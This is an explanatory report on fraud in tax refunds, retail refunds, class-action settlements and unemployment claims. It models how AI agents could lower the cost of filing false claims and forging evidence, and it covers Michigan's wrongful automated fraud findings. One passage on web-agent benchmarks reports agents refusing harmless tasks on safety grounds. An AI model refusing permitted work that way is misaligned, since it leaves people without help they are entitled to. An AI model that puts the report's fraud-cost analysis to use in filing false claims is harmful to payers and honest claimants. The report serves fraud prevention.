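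The tool apparently accepted personal details as proof of identity, and thieves can steal those in bulk. The IRS now tries to prevent identity theft by issuing individual taxpayers a different number, the Identity Protection PIN. It had issued 6.6 million by March 1, 2026, according to TIGTA (2026). That is about one for every 21 individual returns the IRS received that season, so most taxpayers still depend on the filters.

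### How many held returns were honest

The IRS's identity theft filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, which claimed $82.1 billion in refunds. By late November 2025, the IRS had confirmed 329,000 of them as identity theft and had stopped $7.0 billion in refunds, according to TIGTA. Confirmed thefts were about 4% of the returns selected.

Legitimate returns made up an average of 59% of the returns the filters selected from 2018 to 2022, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The filters are less inaccurate than these shares suggest, because they screen so many returns. In 2024 they selected 2.4 million legitimate returns out of 163.5 million filed, so an honest taxpayer had only about a 1.4% chance of being selected.

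The 52% may be too low. By the end of 2024, about 1.8 million of that year's 4.4 million selected returns were neither confirmed thefts nor shown to be legitimate. Thieves filed many of those, since they have good reason to ignore a letter, but others probably came from honest people who had moved house, mistook the letter for a scam or gave up. The figure could also be too high. Between 2023 and 2025 the IRS released almost 634,000 returns without checking who had filed them, because they looked unlikely to be theft, and thieves may have filed a few of them.

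National Taxpayer Advocate figures for the 2026 season show the same pattern. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

| Identity theft filters | January 1 to April 17, 2025 | January 1 to April 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 2.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Taxpayer proved identity | 737,000 | 887,000 |
| Released on IRS records alone | 24,000 | 269,000 |
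| Confirmed identity theft | 68,000 | 59,000 |
| Not yet settled | about 1.5 million | about 1.4 million |

By February 26, 2026, the IRS had confirmed only about 19,000 thefts for the season, according to TIGTA. By mid-April the count had tripled to 59,000, and it will rise further as the IRS confirms more cases, so the table does not show a final error rate.

The biggest improvement is in the number of returns that the IRS released using its own records, which rose elevenfold. Those 269,000 taxpayers did not have to do anything. The IRS has not publicly explained what changed. If it only became more willing to release doubtful returns, the increase also let more fraudulent returns through.

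TIGTA also reports that the IRS saw more fraud on returns with a particular feature, redacted in the published audit, and stopped exempting those returns from some of its filters. Selections rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The number of legitimate returns held therefore rose from about 17,000 to about 131,000, and the number of others from about 61,000 to about 131,000.

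Of the 185,000 additional returns, about 114,000 (62%) were legitimate. The filter had been right most of the time before the change, but it was wrong about most of the returns the change added. An agency that looked only at the 50% average would underestimate how many honest people it would catch each time it widened the filter further. Some of the increase may reflect growth in fraud rather than the new rule, and the IRS was still reviewing returns when it produced these figures.

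### How long honest taxpayers wait

In 2023 and 2024, the IRS processed returns within an average of 13 days after taxpayers proved their identity. TIGTA did not measure how long it took taxpayers to do so, including the time spent waiting for the letter, understanding it and reaching someone who could help.

Verifying a taxpayer's identity can take a long time. The IRS received 2.4 million calls on its identity verification line during the 2026 season and answered 19% of them, after an average of 20 minutes on hold. Many of the calls were probably repeat attempts by the same people. The number of fully staffed local offices fell from 102 to 42 in a year. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS sends its verification letter once and does not follow up, and its online refund tracker often shows only that the return is still being processed.

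In the 2026 season the IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns, and more than a million taxpayers received their refunds later than normal, with an average wait of about 5.5 weeks (National Taxpayer Advocate 2026, press summary). Most suspensions evidently ended quickly. These figures cover all kinds of processing problems, and no published figure gives the average delay for honest people stopped by the identity theft filters. Longer suspensions are often especially hard on low-income families who claim tax credits, because they may need the refund for rent.

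The IRS argues that missing a thief is worse for the victim. When a thief has already filed, the IRS rejects the real taxpayer's electronic return, and the victim has to send a paper return with an identity theft affidavit. These cases took an average of 600 days to close in fiscal year 2026 through April, down from 676 days two years earlier, but more than 500,000 victims were still waiting.

A rough calculation shows when this argument holds. In 2024 the filters held about 13 legitimate returns for each theft the IRS had confirmed by the end of the year. If each of those thefts would otherwise have made a victim wait 600 days, the filters reduced total waiting time as long as they delayed honest taxpayers by less than about 46 days on average. Someone who gets the letter promptly and verifies online will probably wait much less than that, while someone who depends on the phone line may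 wait longer. The calculation leaves out thefts that the IRS had yet to confirm and the $4.2 billion that the filters protected that year, which is a strong reason to keep them. But the IRS is partly responsible for the victims' 600-day waits, and closing their cases faster would weaken its argument for stopping so many honest people.

### When the records arrive late

The income filters selected about 218,000 returns between January and mid-April 2026, down from 250,000 a year earlier. The IRS had cleared 28% of them by then, compared with 42% at the same point in 2025. The National Taxpayer Advocate does not explain the lower clearance rate. The filters may have become better at picking out false returns, or the IRS may have been slower to clear honest ones.

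These checks work only if the IRS already has the records. Employers must send wage statements by January 31, but the deadline for some other income records is March 31, more than two months after the filing season opens. TIGTA looked at two such kinds of income in the 2024 season. About 21 million returns reported at least one of them, and for 16 million of those returns the IRS had no matching record when the taxpayer filed. Those 16 million returns claimed almost $50 billion in refunds.

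Most of that money was surely due. The IRS estimates that an earlier deadline would protect $944 million over ten years, a small fraction of the refunds involved. TIGTA recommended asking Congress for the earlier deadline, and the IRS agreed. Without it, the IRS has to either pay refunds based on what taxpayers report or make millions of people wait for a document that someone else has not yet sent.

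Neither watchdog reports how many false tax returns came from bots or AI agents. The IRS classifies returns by whether the filer was the real taxpayer, not by whether a person or a program filled them in.

### Refunds on the strength of a photograph

In retail, by contrast, investigators have established that AI made some of the claimants' evidence. Many Chinese shopping platforms have offered "refund only", which lets buyers get their money back and keep the goods, much like the returnless refunds of American retailers.

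On November 17, 2025, a customer bought eight live crabs from a seller named Gao in Jiangsu province, and said the next day that six had arrived dead. The buyer sent photographs and videos, and Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27. She then noticed that the crabs' legs looked unnaturally stiff, and that one video showed two males and four females while another showed three of each (Li, 2025, *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*).

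Gao had shipped four male and four female crabs, so either video's count of males and females could have been true on its own. The fake failed because the two videos showed different counts for the same six crabs. Her shipping record made her look closely, but she would have had much less evidence if the buyer had sent only one video.

Few sellers would go to as much trouble over $27 as Gao did. Gao reported the case to the police in Guangzhou, who found that the buyer had made a synthetic video on a phone, detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the refund. In the meantime, Gao had posted a video about the scam and received a privacy complaint and threatening messages from strangers.

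In a larger scheme, a man named Tan ordered expensive fruit, used AI software to make pictures of it looking rotten, claimed refunds and sold the fruit cheaply. He placed more than 100 orders in four months and obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth a little over 16,000 yuan (about $2,200), according to *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster. In 2026, a court in Hengshan county, Hunan province, sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. Without his 2024 fraud conviction, the sentence would probably have been six to nine months.

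Police found 75 phones at Tan's home that he had used in the scheme. The fraud was organised and repeated, but Tan used AI only to make the pictures. Nothing in the broadcaster's account suggests that a bot or an AI agent placed the orders or filed the claims. He obtained 65 items from 100 or more orders, so some of the claims may have failed.

In other cases the only evidence of AI is the seller's judgement. A shoe seller in Yiwu told a buyer to cut up a pair of shoes on camera to get a refund, and received what looked like an AI-made clip. The buyer cut up the real shoes only after the seller insisted. Lu, in the South China Morning Post, describes sellers who suspected that pictures of mouldy fruit and a rusty electric toothbrush, sent around the November 2025 shopping festival, were AI-made. These sellers know their goods and are probably right, but a product can also arrive in a condition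 its seller thinks impossible.

### What sellers and platforms have counted

None of these reports gives the share of refund claims that contain AI-made pictures on any platform. Sellers told Li they feared that such fraud was growing. Press reports of it did increase, but newspapers report more cases once a topic is in the news. The National Retail Federation's estimate for American returns does not count faked pictures separately.

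The documented cases are also small. Tan's roughly 100 orders are the most that any of these reports attributes to one person using AI pictures, while some class action settlements received millions of false claims. Bulk filers may not have moved into retail refunds, since each claim requires a real purchase paid for up front. Or they may have done so unnoticed, because a seller who loses a few dollars on a fake picture usually has no way to find out.

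A platform could measure the problem by paying for the return of goods in a random sample of claims and comparing them with the buyers' pictures. This would work for durable goods such as toothbrushes, but not for perishable ones such as crabs. It would also catch people who photograph real damage that they caused themselves, which image analysis cannot do.

### What a seller can prove

A clothing seller named Li Ran agreed to refund a buyer if the buyer cut up the garment. In the buyer's photograph, the cut edge was suspiciously regular and a bow had disappeared, and a detection tool indicated that the image might be a composite. The buyer dropped the request when Li pointed out these faults, but filed it again the next day and asked the platform to decide. The platform paid the refund over Li's objection. 肖 (2026) reported the case for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*.

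The platform made that decision with the seller's money. The IRS has a stronger reason to check claims, because the government bears the loss if it pays a thief. A platform that refunds too easily keeps its buyers happy and passes the loss to sellers, who also risk bad reviews and a lower ranking if they refuse. Wang Jialin, a Beijing lawyer, told 肖 that a buyer can easily submit an AI-generated picture, but a seller will struggle to prove that it is one. Platforms often compress uploaded images, which can destroy the original file data. To contest a fake picture, one porcelain seller had to get a packing video from the courier, consult the police and deal repeatedly with customer service, and her shop listed nothing new for days.

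Chinese law has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025, but fraudsters have no reason to comply, and the crab video appeared two months after the law took effect. Zhao, a commentator, told China Daily (2025) that platforms know too little about each sale to verify buyers' evidence thoroughly, but should warn sellers about pictures that show clear signs of AI. Zhao also suggested that sellers ask buyers to show several specific actions. This makes fakes harder to produce today, but it also makes more work for honest buyers, and it will help less as video models improve.

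The IRS has a stronger check because it can compare a taxpayer's wage statement, however convincing, with the one the employer sent. AI makes it easier to forge the taxpayer's copy but doesn't change the employer's. The comparison won't catch a thief who knows the victim's real wages, so the IRS also needs to check who is filing.

Sellers also hold records, such as packing videos, courier data and order histories. These can prove that a crab was alive when it left the shop, but the refund depends on whether it was alive on arrival, which only the buyer saw. State agencies had a similar gap in evidence with self-employed claimants during the pandemic.

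Unlike individual sellers, platforms have a record of how often a buyer asks for refunds. In Hengshan, a platform went to the police after noticing that one man kept ordering expensive fruit and claiming that it was rotten. Taobao and Tmall, two of China's largest shopping sites, score buyers on their purchases, refund patterns and feedback from sellers, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV also reports that platforms dropped "refund only" in April 2025, but the Hengshan conviction and Li Ran's dispute suggest that the option survived in some form. Scores have limits, because a banned buyer may return under another account.

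Records of past fraud can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. While Tan was active, several platforms marked all of Hengshan county as high-risk, and sellers refused to ship durians or cherries to any address there. A police officer told 央视新闻 that residents could not buy the fruit online at all. When the IRS holds up an honest taxpayer's refund, the taxpayer at least gets a letter and a way to prove who they are, but the Hengshan residents had no claim to defend and nobody to send proof to.

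## What a false claim costs to file, with and without AI agents

In July 2026 US prosecutors charged Phillip Digennaro, 38, of Greece, New York, with collecting money from class action settlements on false claims. They say he received 27,052 payments worth $1,303,060.59 over four years. The charges are conspiracy, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, and carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Greece man arrested, charged with stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars*. He has not been convicted.

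Administrators' figures on false claims leave out what the filer spends. In this case, Digennaro reportedly paid someone to do the filing, which works out to about a dollar per payment received. Filing was already cheap without AI agents, so their effect depends largely on the other costs of the fraud.

### The charges against Digennaro

Prosecutors say the payments came from about 107 settlements between January 2022 and December 2025. The money went into more than 480 accounts at eight financial institutions, and some went through PayPal. In May 2026 investigators seized about $1.22 million from accounts he controlled. At his home they found doctored documents in fake names and a folder labelled "ready for claims", with subfolders for different lawsuits.

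*After Losing Job and Crypto, Man Falsely Claimed $1.3M* (Claims Journal, 2026) summarises an FBI agent's affidavit about a visit to Digennaro's home. He reportedly told agents there that he had made claims under fictitious names in several hundred class actions and paid a person abroad $600 a month to file them. No court has tested this account.

| Average | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of a payment | $48.17 |
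| Payments per settlement | about 253 |
| Payments per account | about 56 |
| Money received per account | about $2,700 |
| Filing fee over all 48 months | $28,800 |
| Filing fee per payment received | $1.06 |
| Filing fee as a share of the money received | 2.2% |

The last three rows assume that he paid the fee every month for four years. If he paid for less time, filing cost him less. The cost per filing was also lower than $1.06, because the person abroad must have filed some claims that administrators refused. Neither account gives the number of filings. If administrators paid one in four, there were about 108,000 filings at 27 cents each.

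Prosecutors say Digennaro received nine payments totalling $27,060, about $3,007 each, from a settlement over diesel emissions, and submitted at least five fake driving licences to get them. He received 437 payments totalling more than $43,000, about $98 each, from a settlement over the video company Vimeo's use of biometric data. The Vimeo total was nearly 2% of the $2.25 million fund.

Filing labour probably didn't limit him. He was receiving about $27,000 a month, so he could easily have afforded a second filer if more filing was all he needed to earn more. Bank accounts look like a tighter limit. He allegedly spread the 437 Vimeo payments over 227 accounts at five banks, which would have been needless trouble if a few accounts were enough. In the average settlement, though, he received fewer payments than he had accounts. He may also have run short of convincing identities, or filed fewer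 claims to avoid attention.

Greg Rinckey, a lawyer interviewed in WROC's *How did alleged $1M class-action fraud go unnoticed?*, said that opening 30 or more accounts at one bank should raise questions. Digennaro's accounts averaged about 60 per institution. Rinckey also worried that AI will make fake identity documents easier to produce, but the charges as reported describe a paid person and edited documents, with no mention of a bot or AI.

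### When a false filing pays

In a simple model, the expected profit from a false filing is *p·v* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that it leads to a payment, *v* is the value of the payment, and *c* is the full cost of filing, including labour and any documents. Filing is therefore profitable on average when *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. The table gives this break-even chance.

| Cost per filing | $5 payment | $20 payment | $48 payment |
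|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 5% | 2.1% |
| $0.25 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| $0.05 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Administrators of the Grande Cosmetics settlement accepted only 1.8% of its 6.5 million claims. The fund held a little over $6 million, or about $50 per accepted claim before lawyers' fees. Even if every accepted claim had been false, the average filing would have earned about 92 cents, so someone paying $1 per filing would have lost money. At 5 cents per filing, false claims would have been profitable even if nine in ten accepted claims were honest, because the average false filing would still have earned about 9 cents. Rejecting 98% of claims can therefore deter someone who pays people to file without deterring someone who has automated the work.

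In a fixed-fund settlement, *v* also falls as more false claims get through. Filing remains worthwhile until *p·v* drops to *c*, which happens when the payment falls to *c*/*p*. With a fund of *S* dollars and *H* honest claims paid, the number of false filings at that point is *S*/*c* − *H*/*p*. In the earlier example, *S* is $2 million, *H* is 95,000 and *p* is 2%.

| Cost per filing | False filings | False claims paid | Payment per claim |
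|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | none | none | $21.05 |
| $0.25 | 3.25 million | 65,000 | $12.50 |
| $0.05 | 35.25 million | 705,000 | $2.50 |

In the last row, false claims take 88% of the fund, and the filers as a group break even, spending and collecting about $1.76 million. Honest claimants still lose most of their money. To make filing unprofitable from the start at 5 cents a claim, the filter would have to pass fewer than about one in 420 false claims instead of one in 50.

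Real filers can't see how many others are filing, so they may file far fewer claims than these numbers or far more. They probably filed far more in the case where the average payment would have fallen to 6 cents. In a per-claim settlement like Artsana's, extra filings keep paying no matter how many claims are filed.

### Adding a penalty and a limit on accounts

A filer also risks losing the money and going to prison. Investigators seized $1,224,497 from Digennaro, which equals 94% of what he allegedly received, although some of it may have come from elsewhere. If a convicted filer lost that amount and served three years in prison, and would have paid $100,000 to avoid each year, his total loss would be about $1.5 million, or $56 for each of the 27,052 payments.

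If one in ten schemes of this size ended that way, the expected penalty would be $5.64 per payment, more than five times the filing fee. At one in 50, it would be $1.13, about the same as the fee. Nobody knows the real rate, but Rinckey said he had never really seen class action fraud "at this level", so not many such schemes have come to light.

The penalty has little effect on the break-even chance. It applies mainly to paid claims, so the expected profit becomes *p*(*v* − *s*) − *c*, where *s* is the expected penalty per payment. With *s* at $5.64 and *v* at $48, the break-even chance rises from 2.1% to 2.4% for a $1 filing, and from 0.10% to 0.12% for a 5-cent one. For prosecution alone to make such a scheme unprofitable, the authorities would have to catch about 85% of filers. That figure depends heavily on how much filers fear prison, and would fall to 31% if they valued avoiding each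 year there at $1 million.

A limit on payout destinations, by contrast, caps the total. With 480 accounts that each take 56 payments, a filer can receive 26,880 payments, or about $1.29 million at $48 each. Cheaper filing cannot raise that total, but it reduces the cost of reaching it, as the table shows.

| Chance that a filing is paid | Filings needed | Filing cost at $1 each | Filing cost at $0.05 each |
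|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 107,520 | $107,520 | $5,376 |
| 5% | 537,600 | $537,600 | $26,880 |
| 2% | 1.34 million | $1.34 million | $67,200 |
| 0.2% | 13.4 million | $13.4 million | $672,000 |

When a quarter of false claims are paid, cutting the cost of filing each one from $1 to 5 cents saves the filer about $102,000, or 8% of the money received. When only 2% are paid, the same cut turns a loss of about $54,000 into a gain of $1.22 million, before the costs of accounts and any penalty. Cheap filing therefore matters more where payers already refuse nearly every claim than where they pay without asking for proof.

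If banks and administrators together stopped each account after ten payments, the 480 accounts could bring in at most about $230,000. Accounts also cost money to set up. If each cost $50 and could take only one $48 payment, the filer would lose money even if filing were free.

### What an AI agent costs, and how often it succeeds

The cost of 5 cents per filing is an assumption. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of AI agents filing false claims, in real settlements or in a test, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of agents on other web tasks.

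*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in 20 self-hosted web applications, modelled on services such as travel, customer support and personal finance. The two best agents each completed 62.3% of the tasks, with recorded model costs of $166 and $386, or about $0.55 and $1.29 per task attempted. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost about $0.89 and $2.07. At those prices, Digennaro would have saved little or nothing by replacing the person he reportedly paid with an agent. But many of the tasks are harder than typing a name and address into a short form, so an agent would probably file a simple claim for less.

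Office tasks in a controlled setting are cheaper. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best model completed 97.7% of 690 tasks at 35.5 cents each, and another completed 95.5% at 7.6 cents. One recent model in the test outperformed the leading 2024 model at about a hundredth of the cost. An agent could therefore plausibly file a claim for 5 cents, at least on a site that does nothing to keep agents out.

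Live websites are harder for agents. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 real sites, including purchases, job applications and long forms. The test software let each agent work through the site but blocked the final submission, so no order or application went through.

| Test | Tasks | Best completion rate | Cost per task, best agents | Cost per completed task |
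|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, April 2026 | 153 on live sites | 33.3% | $7.51 | about $22.50 |
| *WorkBench Revisited*, June 2026 | 690 office tasks | 97.7% | $0.355 | $0.36 |
| Kerboua and colleagues, November 2026 | 300 on self-hosted sites | 62.3% (two agents) | $0.55 and $1.29 | $0.89 and $2.07 |

On the live sites, the model with the lowest cost per completed task succeeded 24.2% of the time at $0.64 an attempt, or about $2.64 per success. Agents often got stuck on the sites' defences against bots. Some refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, and others filled in a form but stopped before pressing the last button. Stronger models have come out since April, so these figures are probably out of date. But the researchers left out tasks that needed a phone code or a government ID, and payers can add either check to a claim form. Even a much better score would not show that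 agents can pass those checks.

These tests may also understate how well an agent would do at fraud. The ClawBench leaderboard scores separately whether an agent reached the right final submission and whether the contents were correct. In one entry from a newer set of 130 tasks, the agent reached the right submission in 48% of tasks but got the contents right in only 18%. Some of those content errors would not matter to a filer inventing a claimant, as long as the details were consistent and the money could still reach him. For example, a wrong delivery address ruins an honest user's order, but an invented claimant has no correct address to match.

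Consumer AI agents still had trouble with benefit forms in the spring of 2026. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal trial by Propel, a company that makes software for people on benefits. Staff asked two leading agents to fill in California's and Florida's online forms for SNAP, the US food benefit programme, for an invented person, without submitting them. Neither agent finished within an hour without help. Both entered wrong details, guessed at answers they had not been given, and ticked the box confirming they had read the legal statement. Propel warns that careless use of agents could generate millions of low-quality applications, which would burden agencies even if nobody meant to defraud them.

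Progress has still been fast. In *FormFactory* (June 2025), a test built on 25 online forms, every model scored under 5%. The tests differ too much for the gap between 5% and 62.3% to measure the improvement, and some of the recent gain comes from the software around the model. Kerboua and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48% of tasks with one set of tools and 30.3% with another.

### Which costs agents lower

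Paying a person to file claims costs about the same for every form. A bot costs almost nothing per form, but someone has to write a script for each new website. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar form, so it needs little or no preparation. The table compares all three for a single settlement, assuming a person costs $1 per filing and a bot costs $200 for the script plus a tenth of a cent per filing.

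| Filings in one settlement | Paid person | Bot | Agent at $0.89 | Agent at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $200 | $9 | $0.50 |
| 250 | $250 | $200 | $223 | $12.50 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $300 | $89,000 | $5,000 |

Bots are cheapest for very large numbers of claims, which fits the view that programs made most of the 723 million blocked attempts of 2024. At $0.89, an agent costs about as much as a paid person. If that dropped to 5 cents, agents would be far cheaper for filing a few hundred claims per settlement, the pattern alleged against Digennaro. Someone could then file a few claims in each of many settlements too small to justify a script, and no single administrator would see many of them.

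Agents would help less with finding settlements, because administrators have to advertise them and news sites list them. Digennaro reportedly filed claims in several hundred. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 tasks such as looking things up on the live web, comparing options and planning. The best agents passed 54.55%, which is good enough to save a filer some reading.

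AI probably makes a bigger difference to the cost of forging documents. Suppose a person needs an hour to forge a convincing document, at a cost of $20, and filing costs another $1. For a $3,007 payment, the filer breaks even if 0.7% of claims succeed. For a $48 payment, 44% must succeed. Requiring proof of purchase has therefore protected small payments partly because forgery cost too much, whether or not the administrator could spot a fake. If AI cuts the cost of the document to 50 cents, the break-even rate for the $48 payment drops to about 3%, and most of that protection disappears.

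AI agents also make long-running fraud cheaper. A ghost student has to seem present for weeks, and prosecutors say fraudsters already use AI for coursework. Ten sessions at $7.51, the highest average cost on the live sites, would come to about $75. At that cost, enrolling ghost students to collect a $2,000 student aid refund would be profitable if more than about 4% of the enrolments succeeded. Buyers in China have used AI-made photographs to claim retail refunds, and a fake picture already costs little compared with the goods, which the buyer has to pay for up front.

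### Which costs remain

Cheaper filing does not help a false claimant when the payer has a record that contradicts the claim, such as the wage statements employers send the IRS, because the probability of payment, *p*, is then close to zero.

A false claim filed by an agent still needs somewhere for the payout to go, and banks run their own identity checks before opening an account. AI may make those checks easier to beat. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that criminals had used them in services that supply synthetic identities. If AI lowers the cost of identities and accounts as well as the cost of filing, the cap on payments rises, which would matter much more than cheaper filing alone.

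The credit bureau TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) reports that the company's business customers suspected fraud in 8.3% of attempts to create an account in 2025, 18% more than in 2024. The figure covers accounts of all kinds and includes breaches of company policy that may not be fraud. TransUnion also sells fraud detection.

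Prosecutors can still trace the money, as they did in the student aid cases. An agent might remove one source of evidence, because it replaces paid helpers who could testify. But an AI company may keep records of what its customers do and can pass them to the authorities. It wouldn't have these records for models that people download and run themselves. The best downloadable model in Kerboua and colleagues' test completed 60.7% of tasks, less than two percentage points behind the leaders.

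### What AI companies have found

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on criminals they have caught using their models. These reports are the best public evidence of how people who file fraudulent claims use AI, because the companies can see what users asked for.

Most of the fraud in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports involves deceiving a victim into paying. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT to write scripts, impersonate people, translate and keep victims talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling schemes and posed as law enforcement. The fraud chapter of Anthropic's 2025 report includes a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and the profiling of victims from stolen data. Some of these methods, especially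 fake identities, are also used in claims fraud, but none of these cases involves filing false claims with a payer.

People also did much of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that used both an automated chatbot and requests people typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the same cases, notes that criminals typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

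AI can also make bots cheaper without filing claims itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a political influence campaign who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage posts on several platforms. A claims filer could ask for a form-filling script in the same way. An ordinary bot would then file the claims, and the administrator could not tell that AI had written its code. This would reduce the $200 script cost in the cost table and make bots worthwhile for smaller settlements.

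Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and scams and fraud are one of its seven areas of harm. Reports like this can't be used to estimate how common a kind of fraud is, because they describe selected cases that a company caught on its own service. A group that runs its own model would not appear in them.

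Wider fraud statistics are also inconclusive. TransUnion says generative AI has "likely" increased the scale of criminal activity, but its customers recorded less suspected fraud overall in 2025. In the United States, the volume fell by 41% in retail and 19% in insurance, and rose by 19% in government, from a low level. TransUnion suggests that the overall decline may reflect criminals using AI to pick more profitable tactics. A rise would have been at least as easy to attribute to AI, so the figures are weak evidence either way.

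Researchers could measure part of this safely by building a copy of a settlement website, giving agents invented claimants, and recording how many claims the agents complete and at what cost, much as Zhang and colleagues did with everyday tasks. An administrator could then run those claims through its usual checks without paying any of them, which would give an estimate of *p* as well as *c*. The results would hold only for that administrator's checks and that year's models.

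## Honest claimants stopped by fraud checks

Payers seldom learn what happened to the honest people whom their fraud checks stopped. Epiq did not publish an estimate of how many real booster seat buyers it refused, and the US Education Department has not published how many students gave up at its camera check. Michigan is an exception. Its software accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and the state later re-examined the cases and withdrew about 70% of the accusations.

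### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and, if they did not match, flagged the claim and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the system issued a fraud finding if the claimant chose certain answers or did not reply, and no staff member had to review the case.

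A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan summarised the complaint of people who sued over the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* They said claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire that did not explain why the agency suspected them. By their account, the software searched six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

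Many of the mismatches arose because employers report wages by the quarter and the software spread each total evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no wages for the other nine weeks. The software would have assigned $400 to every week, so all nine weeks of benefits would have looked like fraud. At $300 a week, the agency would have demanded repayment of $2,700 in benefits plus $10,800 in penalties, or $13,500 before interest. According to the complaint, typical demands were $10,000 to $50,000.

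The state stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. The table shows what its reviewers found when they went back over the cases.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, reported in late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: flagged by software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
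| Final review: both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% figure comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), and the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made it the best-known figure. The final percentages come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except the total, which is based on the 43,928 reversals reported in the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The first 22,427 cases were probably among the 40,195 that software decided alone. If so, reviewers reversed about 74% of the rest of that group, and 93% overstates the error rate for all 40,195.

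Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also withdrew findings they couldn't prove. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals up to then to averaged wages. Reviewers let such a finding stand only if the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't. A few of the people cleared may therefore have cheated, but the agency had no good evidence against them.

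Mistakes also occurred in cases sent to investigators, where reviewers reversed 44% of the findings. The agency may have sent them the stronger cases, so the lower rate doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors.

None of the 62,784 cases had gone to appeal. MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as grounds for a fraud finding, but the review showed that silence was poor evidence of fraud. Many people may not have known they had been accused.

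### What the accusations cost, and the settlement

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it accepted that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. Patti Jo Cahoo, who sued in federal court, said she learned of the fraud finding against her only when the agency refused her new claim, and that she then lost her home.

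The people who sued had less success in the federal case. By 2023 four of them remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent each a questionnaire and notices with 30 days to protest. None lost money until months or years later. The appeals judges did not decide whether such a procedure was lawful, but they ruled for two agency supervisors because earlier cases had not clearly established that it was unlawful.

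In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman's case that people could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The $20 million settlement reached a small share of the people harmed. The agency estimated that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). An earlier ruling limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.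 If the state paid all 3,206, the average was about $6,200 before lawyers' fees, and the settlement reached 8% of the 40,000. Separately, the agency had begun refunding $20.8 million in 2017.

Michigan has since passed a law that bars fraud findings based only on mismatches found by a computer. The state's MiDAS system looked for claimants who lied about their own work. In 2020 the larger problem was thieves who used other people's names, and many states responded by checking claimants' faces.

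### How ID.me checks a face

After the heavy losses on pandemic unemployment benefits, at least 25 state agencies hired ID.me, a private company that verifies identities online. It checked nearly 10 million people seeking unemployment benefits between March 2020 and February 2022, according to ID.me (2022), a letter from the company's lawyers to Congress. The check works like this:

1. The applicant uploads a picture of a driving licence, passport or state ID card.
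2. The applicant takes a selfie.
3. Software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document.
4. The company looks for the person in financial and phone company records.
5. If any of this fails, the applicant joins a video call, shows identity documents to a member of staff and answers for them there.

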